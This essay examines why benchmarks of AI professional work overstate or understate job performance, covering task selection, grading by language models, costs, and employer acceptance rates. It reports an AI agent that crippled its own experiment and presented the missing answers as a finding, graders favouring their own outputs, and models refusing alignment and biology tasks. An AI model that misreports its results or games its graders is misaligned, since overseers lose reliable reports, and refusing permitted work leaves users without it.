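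Scores also depend on settings. OpenAI lists 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, well above the figure of about 40% in Sun and colleagues' results. OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of tasks can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.5 in Codex fully passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam and none of the hardest. Reports that agents almost always fail this benchmark refer to the hardest group, which has only 38 tasks.

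### The rest of an account manager's job

In one public GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. According to Brand and Burnham's summary, the model gets the client's request and an Excel sheet with prices. It has to find certain World Health Organization standards online, make sure the quote meets them, and deliver an Excel file.

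An account manager normally does several other things before and after writing the quote. The right-hand column shows which of them the benchmark supplies, tests or omits.

| Part of the work | In the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Find out what the client wants | Supplied, as a written request |
| Locate the current price list | Supplied, as a spreadsheet |
| Find the standards that apply | Tested, using web search |
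| Work out the prices and write the quote | Tested |
| Ask the client about anything unclear | Omitted |
| Settle delivery dates or a discount with colleagues | Omitted |
| Negotiate changes and revise the quote | Omitted |
| Answer for the result if the quote is wrong | Omitted |

Preparing the parts that a benchmark supplies can take a lot of work. A company may have three price lists, one that expired last month and another that applies only to hospitals with an existing contract. The client may have asked for 40 patient monitors because they bought 40 last time, though a five-minute call would reveal that they are opening a second ward. A model that receives the right price list and a settled request can't choose the wrong list or overlook the second ward.

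The omitted parts also change what counts as good work. If the client replies that the quote is 15% over budget, the account manager has to decide whether to lower the price, suggest a cheaper model or accept losing the sale. If the quote promises equipment that doesn't meet the standard, someone at the company has to correct the mistake.

Suppose the tested parts take five hours and everything else in the table takes another five. The task's representativeness, r in the formula for the captured share, would then be 0.5. This split is invented, and GDPval's time estimates don't provide a real one because they cover only the assignment as written. The split would also differ between account managers, since a long-standing client who orders the same equipment every year may need no conversation.

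Experts who reviewed GDPval's public tasks gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, and graders judged 89% of the prompts to be about as specific as real instructions. I think the tasks can be realistic and still leave out part of the work, because professionals often receive clear written assignments. For example, a junior employee may get the request, the price list and a note about the format from a manager who has already spoken to the client. The benchmark then captures most of the junior employee's task, and the work it leaves out is the manager's.

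To test how much the detailed instructions help, OpenAI shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the context. Newer models may cope better, since OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as good at filling in routine gaps and asking questions when the answer matters. In the shortened tasks, however, the model still had no client to ask.

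Brand and Burnham are concerned that in all three benchmarks they review, the model receives one prompt, works alone and hands in one set of outputs. The Remote Labor Index departs less from ordinary practice, since freelancers usually have little context beyond the client's brief, though they too get questions and requests for changes. APEX-Agents makes the model search through files, but the model still works without other people. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate carrying out tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, much as programmers already do. They don't think even near-perfect scores would show that AI could do whole jobs unaided.

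### Why the scores are so far apart

Length is one plausible reason, since a longer task gives a model more chances to make mistakes. GDPval's results fit this explanation. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The Remote Labor Index has much longer tasks. One of its public projects, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, took the freelancer 60 hours.

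But task length can't explain why APEX-Agents is harder than GDPval. Its tasks take an average of two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the top score in February was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. Possible reasons include the irrelevant files in APEX-Agents, which make it possible for a model to use the wrong company's figures, and the lack of web access.

The two benchmarks also set different standards. In GDPval, the model's output has to be at least as good as one professional's, and that professional may have made mistakes. In APEX-Agents, the output has to meet a list of criteria, which a human professional might not fully meet either. Work that scores 30% on a rubric could therefore be closer in quality to work with a 74% win-or-tie rate than one would expect from the percentages. To find out, someone would have to grade the same outputs both ways.

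GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are easier to compare because both use people to judge the model's output against a human's, so grading is unlikely to explain much of the 70-point gap between them in February. Besides length, the most obvious difference between their tasks is the kind of output. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and typically produce documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index requires video, sound and 3D models, which Brand and Burnham describe as a general weakness of AI at the time. That weakness has probably shrunk since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. I expect current models to score well above 4% on the Remote Labor Index, though success on design exercises may not carry over to a 60-hour project.

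Agents' Last Exam also involves a lot of specialised software. For 34% of its public tasks, the main tool is a program with a graphical interface, but agents often wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the agent mainly lacked knowledge of the field. If so, handling graphical programs better would not fix most of the failures by itself.

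Strict grading lowers scores further. Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam give no credit unless the output meets a required condition. For example, if the instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, the score is zero, however accurate the rest of the part would be. On GDPx, grading in finance and law is all-or-nothing by default, and at launch nearly every model scored zero in both fields. Kan and colleagues later used partial credit for these two fields in an alternative ranking to tell the models apart.

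Neither all-or-nothing grading nor partial credit is right for all work. A machinist can't use a toolpath that is 95% safe, and a court may reject a filing that lacks one required document. But a consultant can fix two weak slides in a presentation of 20 and still save most of a day. A zero under all-or-nothing grading could mean that the output was useless or that it needed ten minutes of corrections.

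### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Benchmark developers also have a reason to prefer hard tasks. If every model scores 95%, the benchmark can't show which is best, and model developers stop reporting their scores on it. The APEX-Agents review process used language models to make tasks harder, among other steps. Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. Kan and colleagues discuss how hard it is to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, which suggests they were aiming for roughly that rate.

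Selecting difficult tasks can make a benchmark much harder than the job. Suppose an accountant gets 100 assignments, and a model can do 80 of them well. A benchmark developer who wants a difficult test keeps the 20 that the model fails and five that it passes. The model scores 20% on the benchmark, even though all the tasks come from real work and it could do 80% of the accountant's assignments.

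Some of those 20 failures may also have been bad luck. If a model passes a task half the time, it could easily fail when the developer selects tasks and pass a month later. Scores on such a benchmark can therefore rise a little after launch even if models don't improve.

Removing tasks that models find too easy lowers a benchmark's score, while removing tasks that involve conversation, private data or uncheckable output raises it. A benchmark based on an accountant's job might leave out processing a routine invoice because models find it too easy, and interviewing an employee about a suspicious payment because nobody can package it as a file. It would keep a difficult but well-documented tax calculation. The model's score could therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on the whole job.

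Benchmarks probably differ in whether they overstate or understate how well models would do the job. GDPval screened out only very simple tasks and supplies unusually complete information, so its scores are more likely to overstate how well a model would do in the full job. APEX-Agents and GDPx emphasize difficulty more, so they may understate how well models handle the ordinary desk work in their fields. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects, filtered mainly by how people can grade them, not by whether models fail. Its very low score in February shows that a benchmark can be hard without selecting tasks that models fail.

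Ageing can also make a task easier than intended. More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% have to be done as if from a date that has now passed. One such task is to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025. An analyst at the start of that year had to make forecasts, but a model doing the task today can look up what happened.

### When the test set-up holds the model back

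A low score may also reflect the tools the testers provided. A language model can't open files or run programs on its own. It needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Brand and Burnham argue that weak harnesses probably made models look less able than they were on both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents.

In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour for projects that took people days, on computers with little of the relevant software. One set-up used the operating system Ubuntu, which doesn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so models had to use less capable alternatives. Another relied on a separate AI system, Veo 3, to generate videos. When Veo garbled the text in a video, the model under test lost the comparison. The developers later added software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus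 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the original set-up was not the only reason for the low scores.

The APEX-Agents harness gives models 79 tools, many of which just wrap well-known Python packages in new commands. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better using the packages directly, as they can in an ordinary coding agent.

The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 fully passed 7.2% of tasks in the Codex harness and 20.5% in OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, scores were much closer, ranging from 19.1% to 24.0% across the five harnesses that Sun and colleagues compared. They estimate that among well-engineered systems, the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of harness.

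Better instructions alone can improve a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work, including by turning each page into an image and looking for errors, and its win rate on GDPval rose by five percentage points. A company that uses a model every day has time to find such improvements, and can also give the model the company's own templates and software. For tasks that the model can nearly do, a benchmark score from a generic set-up may understate what such a company would achieve.

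On GDPx, safety restrictions also lower some scores. Models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, or a separate safety system blocks the work. Kan and colleagues therefore publish one ranking with these fields and one without. The full ranking is more informative for a biology company that wants to use the public version of a model, because the company can't use the model for tasks it refuses. When forecasting what AI will be able to do, it is better to treat a refused task as missing evidence than as a failure.

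## Why is the rest of professional work hard to test?

Benchmark developers usually leave work out because they can't say in advance what a good result would look like, or because checking whether a result is good would take too long or cost too much.

### Obstacles in five jobs

A consultant's advice on whether a retailer should expand into Poland has no answer key, and two experienced partners may disagree about whether it is good. GDPval's graders also disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which an expert had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts for a second opinion. In about 23% of these ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work.

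Experts agree more when they judge small, specific points. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two investment bankers check AI-made spreadsheets and presentations against long lists of criteria. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. But someone has to choose the criteria first, and the partners who disagree about Poland would probably choose different ones.

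A tax adviser may not learn whether the authorities will accept a plan until they audit the client three years later. By then, few people would care how well a 2026 model had done. Benchmark developers can instead have a reviewer grade the written plan. The reviewer will catch a wrong rate or a missed deadline, but can't be sure how the authorities will treat an unusual arrangement.

An insurance claims adjuster may know that one local garage inflates its estimates, although nobody has written this down. Many of the written records are confidential because they contain medical and financial details. To get around such problems, Mercor had professionals invent most of the companies and projects in its APEX-Agents benchmark. Teams played partners, associates and a client for five to ten days, exchanging messages and drafts (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026). Each project contains 166 files on average.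 But a company with ten days of history has few unwritten habits, and the developers made sure that the files contain everything a task requires.

A shop manager's job is hard to test partly because workers react to the manager's decisions. Luna, an AI agent that manages a San Francisco store for the start-up Andon Labs, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder first, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). A benchmark could easily provide the timesheets and the policy and ask for a decision, but it would be much harder to include a worker who disputes the record, or colleagues who start looking for other jobs because of how the manager handled it.

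Developers can have a second language model play the worker, but the test shows only how the manager deals with a simulated person. Grading the conversation is also difficult. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated consulting conversations, compared its AI grader with three human raters on 500 transcripts. The grader and the raters agreed well overall, but less well on communication and quantitative reasoning.

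Vidgen and colleagues also asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. Core activities, which informed the design of the benchmark's tasks, took up only 47% of their time. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. Even a perfect benchmark of core activities would therefore capture less than half of working time in these professions.

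An annual audit takes weeks, and the auditor's early choices affect the later work. If the auditor samples the wrong invoices in week one, the conclusions in week four may be wrong even though every calculation is right. A benchmark developer could split the audit into two-hour tasks and supply correct files for each, but then mistakes could not build up as they do over a long project.

### Grading by language model

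Expert graders are slow, so most benchmarks of this kind use a language model to grade. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example. An investment firm is considering buying a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies. The model being tested is given a financial spreadsheet and must calculate the investors' returns if the firm sells the business in 2028 or in 2029.

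An expert has written a rubric of ten criteria, each with a number and a tolerance. For one criterion, the correct annual return for the 2028 sale is 29.79%, and any answer from 29.49% to 30.09% passes. The grading model reads the output and marks each criterion as pass or fail. An output that passes seven criteria would score 70%.

For this to work, the task needs one right answer, so the prompt specifies how to divide the profit, when the sale takes place, how to round and what counts as value created. At a real firm, the associate might have to settle some of these points with a colleague.

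Reported agreement between AI graders and experts varies a lot. In the table, F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with 1 being perfect. The accounting figure comes from *APEX-Accounting* (2026), another benchmark in Mercor's series.

| Tasks | What the grader decides | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Whether the AI's or the human's work is better | 66%, compared with 71% between experts |
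| Business cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | How many points an open answer earns | Correlation of 0.54, close to that between experts |
| Banking tasks in Dücker and colleagues' study | Whether spreadsheets and slides meet a median of 104 criteria per task | 81% to 91%, compared with 92% between experts |
| *APEX-Accounting* | Whether the work meets 9 to 20 criteria per task | F1 of 0.970 |
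| APEX-Agents | Whether an answer, usually text, meets about four criteria | 98.5% |

Graders seem to do best when a criterion requires little judgment. Archipelago, the grading software released with APEX-Agents, was less reliable on tasks that looked more like a banker's full assignment. It got 10.3% of criteria wrong when Dücker and colleagues tested it on tasks from *BankerToolBench* (2026), compared with 1.5% in Vidgen and colleagues' own check. The *BankerToolBench* tasks take five hours and end in spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. *BankerToolBench* reports that the banking tasks in APEX-Agents take only 1.36 hours on average and that 17% of them require a file.

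A grader's 10% error rate matters most under all-or-nothing grading. If errors are independent, a grader with a 1.5% error rate judges all four criteria of a task correctly 94% of the time. At a 10% error rate, this falls to 66%. A rubric score is less affected because some wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out.

Errors that favour one model don't cancel out. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested model graders on criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to avoid commas. When an output failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of different models as graders reduced the bias but didn't eliminate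 it. Some models showed no such bias, and on HealthBench Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than it graded others.

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave AI graders a scale with a description of each score. Changing only the order of the descriptions changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some models tended to pick the first option and others the last, and averaging over a few random orders removed much of the error. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that AI graders favour longer answers.

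### The price of 200 long tasks

Human grading avoids some of these biases, but it is expensive. Suppose a developer wants 200 tasks that each take an expert 30 hours, wants three experts to grade every output, and pays experts $100 an hour. The wage data in GDPval imply about $54 an hour, but Patwardhan and colleagues think such experienced people cost more.

GDPval's reviewers took 109 minutes to assess work that takes 404 minutes to do, or 27% as long. At the same ratio, grading a 30-hour task would take about eight hours.

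| Step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One expert does each task, to provide a reference (200 × 30) | 6,000 | $600,000 |
| Three experts grade one model's outputs (200 × 3 × 8) | 4,800 | $480,000 |
| Total for the first model | 10,800 | $1,080,000 |

Each additional model costs $480,000, so comparing ten models would cost $5.4 million. If graders never needed more than 109 minutes, no matter how long the task, grading would cost about $110,000 per model. These estimates don't include the cost of writing and reviewing the tasks.

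By contrast, Dücker and colleagues paid $9.81 in model fees to grade 24 banking tasks with their own grading software, Gandalf. At that rate, grading 200 tasks would cost about $80. They could afford to have human experts check only those 24 of the 100 tasks in *BankerToolBench*.

Even after spending a million dollars, the developer has a fairly imprecise result. If a model succeeds on half of 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

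1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points.

The model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%. Hiring more graders wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from having only 200 tasks. The table shows how many tasks of other lengths the same 6,000 hours of expert work would cover.

| Hours per task | Number of tasks | Margin of error on a score of 50% |
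|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | ±1.8 points |
| 7 | 857 | ±3.3 points |
| 30 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 150 | 40 | ±15.5 points |

Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, since both tend to fail the hard ones, but a three-point lead on 200 tasks would still mean little. Results for a single occupation are much less precise. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each of its 44 occupations, which gives a margin of error of more than 40 points, so a forecaster interested only in accountants can learn very little from it.

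Cost alone may not be a lasting obstacle. In a podcast by Epoch AI, its researchers Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski argue that benchmarks costing millions are worth paying for as AI becomes more important. Burnham suggests comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue. A university department that wants to check the companies' results may still be unable to afford such benchmarks.

### The classic recipe

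For years, developers avoided most of these costs by choosing tasks with four features described in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). The tasks used only text, were easy to grade, took experts no more than several hours and were still too hard for AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had all four features and lasted about two years before top scores left little room for improvement. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of these features and accepting that the benchmark will take more time and money.

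Adding images seems to be the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. One person can still build a useful test like this in a week.

Longer tasks need more computing and preparation, and they stay easy to grade only if someone can specify the result precisely. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but it can compare its version with the original as often as needed. Clients who hire a lawyer or a designer usually can't provide a finished version to check the work against.

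Benchmarks that give up easy grading need expert judges. Epoch AI suggests using people who already judge such work. In 2025, for example, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. Scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story contests could do something similar. But Burnham notes that some academic fields are already short of reviewers, and developers couldn't quickly run each new model through such a process.

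The remaining option is to set tasks that no human expert has completed, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. Suitable problems are hard to find, and a handful of them doesn't produce a simple percentage score. We also learn little from them about ordinary professional work, which people already know how to do.

### Gradable work is also trainable work

The difficulty of grading may affect what models can do as well as what we can measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Dücker and colleagues point out that developers use the same environments for testing and for this kind of training. An automatically graded test of journal entries, for example, provides most of what a developer needs to train a model to write them.

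This is harder to do for an interview with a nervous employee about a suspicious payment. Models may therefore have practised the untested part of an accountant's job least. If so, their scores on the tested part will overstate how well they do the rest, and may also rise faster than their performance on the rest.

The gap may not be large. Models learn about interviews and negotiations from their training text, and AI companies may have private exercises for work that no public benchmark covers. Burnham expects these companies are already trying to collect examples from inside other businesses. Epoch AI also leaves open how far training carries over to work that is harder to check.

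Training on automatic grades can also teach a model the grader's biases. A grader biased toward long answers will reward long reports, even when the client wanted one page. Pombal and colleagues warn of a loop in which models learn to produce output that they themselves rate highly, without getting better at the task.

### Case studies, cafés and in-house trials

Researchers can also watch an AI attempt one large piece of real work instead of using a standard benchmark. CRUX, a research collaboration, runs evaluations in settings where nobody can define success precisely or grade it automatically. Burnham suggests repeating such case studies about every four months, on things AI clearly can't do yet, to notice when it becomes able to do them.

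Case studies can include nearly everything that benchmarks leave out, but there are few of them. A model that succeeds only half the time still has a 6% chance of succeeding in all four of four case studies. Results also depend on the researcher's decisions. When Nicholas Carlini had Anthropic's models write a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, he stopped once progress seemed to stall. Adamczewski's impression is that he decided this mostly by gut feeling. Another researcher might have continued for a week and reported a different result.

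Andon Labs has gone furthest in this direction by letting an AI agent, Mona, run a café in Stockholm. Mona started with about $21,000 and instructions to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Fortune (2026) adds that Mona interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers.

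Mona was much worse at ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and sometimes failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona lost access to past orders once they no longer fit into the text the model can process at one time. A benchmark task that supplied a tidy list of past orders would have missed this problem.

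The café also shows how long some results take to appear. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May, the café had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Andon Labs hoped this mainly reflected setup costs. Six months later, the café still made no profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

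It is hard to say how much of this is Mona's fault. Many cafés with human managers lose money, and Andon Labs has no human-managed café with the same budget, street and opening date to compare. Mona also runs on one model with one set of tools, and a different model or different tools might do better. The profit figure combines hundreds of decisions, and a poor location could outweigh many good decisions. The list of Mona's orders is probably more informative than the profit.

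An in-house trial is less dramatic and easier to repeat. In Burnham's example, an insurer's junior claims adjuster writes a report and a senior adjuster approves it. The company can put AI-written reports through the same process, using its own confidential files and a reviewer it already pays. Epoch AI's staff have tried a similar trial with their own work.

Such trials probably give the company better evidence than any public benchmark. They are less useful to everyone else, because the company may never publish the results and another insurer may have different standards. Managers are also likely to try AI first on the reports they expect it to handle well.

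### Better models as graders

Many of these obstacles may shrink as AI improves. If better models are also better graders, developers can afford to test more kinds of work. *APEX-Accounting* provides some evidence for this, since the cheap model DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with experts as well as the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 did. AI also helps build the tests. Adamczewski guesses, with little confidence, that it doubles his speed, though he and Burnham find that models are still poor at choosing good tasks.

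Newer models are not always better graders. Dücker and colleagues tried eight models in Gandalf and measured how well each identified criteria that the work failed to meet. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.895. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.849, below the older GPT-5.4 at 0.892.

The design of the grading software can matter more than the model. One grader, Gandalf, can open the original files, run code and check whether the agent sent a message. Another, Archipelago, reads only extracted text and a record of changed files. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, Gandalf misgraded 5.3% of criteria, while Archipelago misgraded 21.8%.

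Better graders should help most with length and cost, since a model can read four weeks of audit files in minutes. Better models could also play more convincing clients and employees in simulated conversations. They will help less with the tax plan, because its outcome depends on an audit that hasn't happened yet. They will also help less with the garage that inflates its estimates, unless someone writes down that it does. A grader can pick one partner's advice on Poland over the other's, but developers check graders against expert opinion, and here the experts disagree.

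## Would work that scores well be accepted by an employer?

Employers would reject much of the work that scores well, judging by the few studies that compare scores with users' decisions. Employers care about the acceptance rate, the share of outputs they would use without further edits, and a rubric score can be much higher. For example, a report that meets 13 of 20 criteria scores 65%, but somebody still has to find and fix the seven faults before a client sees it.

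The best evidence comes from software, because the people responsible for an open-source project's code, called maintainers, already decide whether to accept each proposed change. They either merge it into the official version or ask for corrections.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, which is scored by running automated tests from the original human fix. A score of 60% means that the model's patches passed these tests for 60% of the problems, but the projects may not have accepted all of those patches.

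For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written a patch. They decided whether to accept each patch and gave their main reason for each rejection.

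Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years ago. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

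The two gaps together imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. Maintainers would therefore have accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

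Strictness about small details doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. For only the models that were the best when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

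The set-up may have favoured the human patches a little, since maintainers could have recognised code already in their project. Each model also had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after getting comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. All five models are now more than a year old.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In METR's sample, though, such rejections seem to have been rare. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

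METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) gives more detail on what tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, such as writing a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. Human maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed all the human-written tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

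Four of those 15 patches had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which a project needs to detect whether a later change breaks the code. Three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each patch that had passed, and an average of 42 minutes per patch across all 15. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects, and the first is based on only four patches.

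The acceptance rates of zero in 2025 and about 40% in 2026 are not directly comparable. In the later review, METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches had in 2025. The human fixes in the later review also averaged about 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in 2025. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much.

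### A research group tests its own tasks

Tests can settle at least some questions about code. Epoch AI has tried AI on work where that is often impossible. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people had done at the organisation (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). He counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough for him to use, and the agents failed all three.

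In October, Epoch AI expanded this to 11 tasks in its Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

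The rubrics listed what Epoch AI expects from its own staff. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the organisation would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra limited the length of those models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models can do. Such a report might well earn credit for running the experiment and writing it up clearly, even though its main conclusion is wrong. An editor who didn't check the settings could have published it.

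For a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it put so much information into a graphic that readers would struggle to find the point. An Epoch AI designer produced a simple chart from the same request. In general, models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

Epoch AI found one task that AI could take over. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers removed that task from the test, and staff now partly automate it in their daily work. If the researchers had kept it as a twelfth task with full marks and equal weight, the leaders' average would have been about 68% and Fable's acceptance rate one in 12. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the test difficult but also keeps the acceptance rate near zero, however much of the organisation's work AI takes over.

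Eleven tasks is also a small sample. A model whose work Epoch AI would accept 20% of the time would have about a 9% chance of failing all 11.

Newer models didn't change the result. On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of overall benchmark performance.

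A research publisher may be pickier than most employers, and the people who set the standard here know the house style very well. The Remote Labor Index better reflects what paying clients want. Its main measure, the automation rate, is the share of freelance projects on which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out and about 4% in February. Part of the increase comes from better software around the models.

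Some benchmark developers now combine rubric scores with head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, where the comparisons cover analysis and presentation. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first on presentation but came second overall.

### The same benchmark with new tasks

An employer's tasks are also new to the model, while a public benchmark's tasks may not be. Mercor has built an extended version of GDPval with held-out tasks, which model developers haven't seen. Its leaderboard lists both scores for five models.

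| Model | OpenAI's public tasks | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The public scores aren't comparable with the 79.9% that led Mercor's leaderboard in August. Opus 4.8 came out before then and now scores 84.5%, so the grading or the settings have probably changed.

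The lower scores may be a result of training. Anyone can download OpenAI's 220 public tasks, so a developer might train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Perhaps more likely, developers train models on similar tasks with similar grading, which would raise the public score without any copying. Alternatively, Mercor's tasks may be harder. Mercor doesn't explain on its leaderboard how it wrote or chose them, and it sells private test sets, so it benefits if public ones look unreliable.

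If the new tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, difficulty alone would have lowered all five scores about equally. It could therefore explain at most the 13 points that Fable 5 lost. The other four models lost another 9 to 14 points, which would have to come from some advantage they had on the public tasks.

Harder tasks may not affect all models equally. If Fable 5 is the strongest of the five, its score might drop the least on difficult work. That wouldn't explain why it had the lowest public score, though with 220 tasks a gap of six or seven points could be partly due to chance. Anthropic made three of the five models, and their scores fell by between 13 and 26 points, so differences in how companies treat public benchmarks can't fully explain why some models' scores fell more than others.

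Both explanations are probably partly right. Testing a model that finished training before OpenAI published the tasks in 2025 could help separate them. That model can't have seen the tasks, so if its score also fell by 20 points on Mercor's version, most of the decline would come from difficulty.

An employer has less need to know the cause. If its assignments resemble Mercor's tasks, a score of about 63% is a better guide to Opus 5's performance than 85.6%, though neither score measures how often an employer would accept the work.

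### Fast work that needs checking

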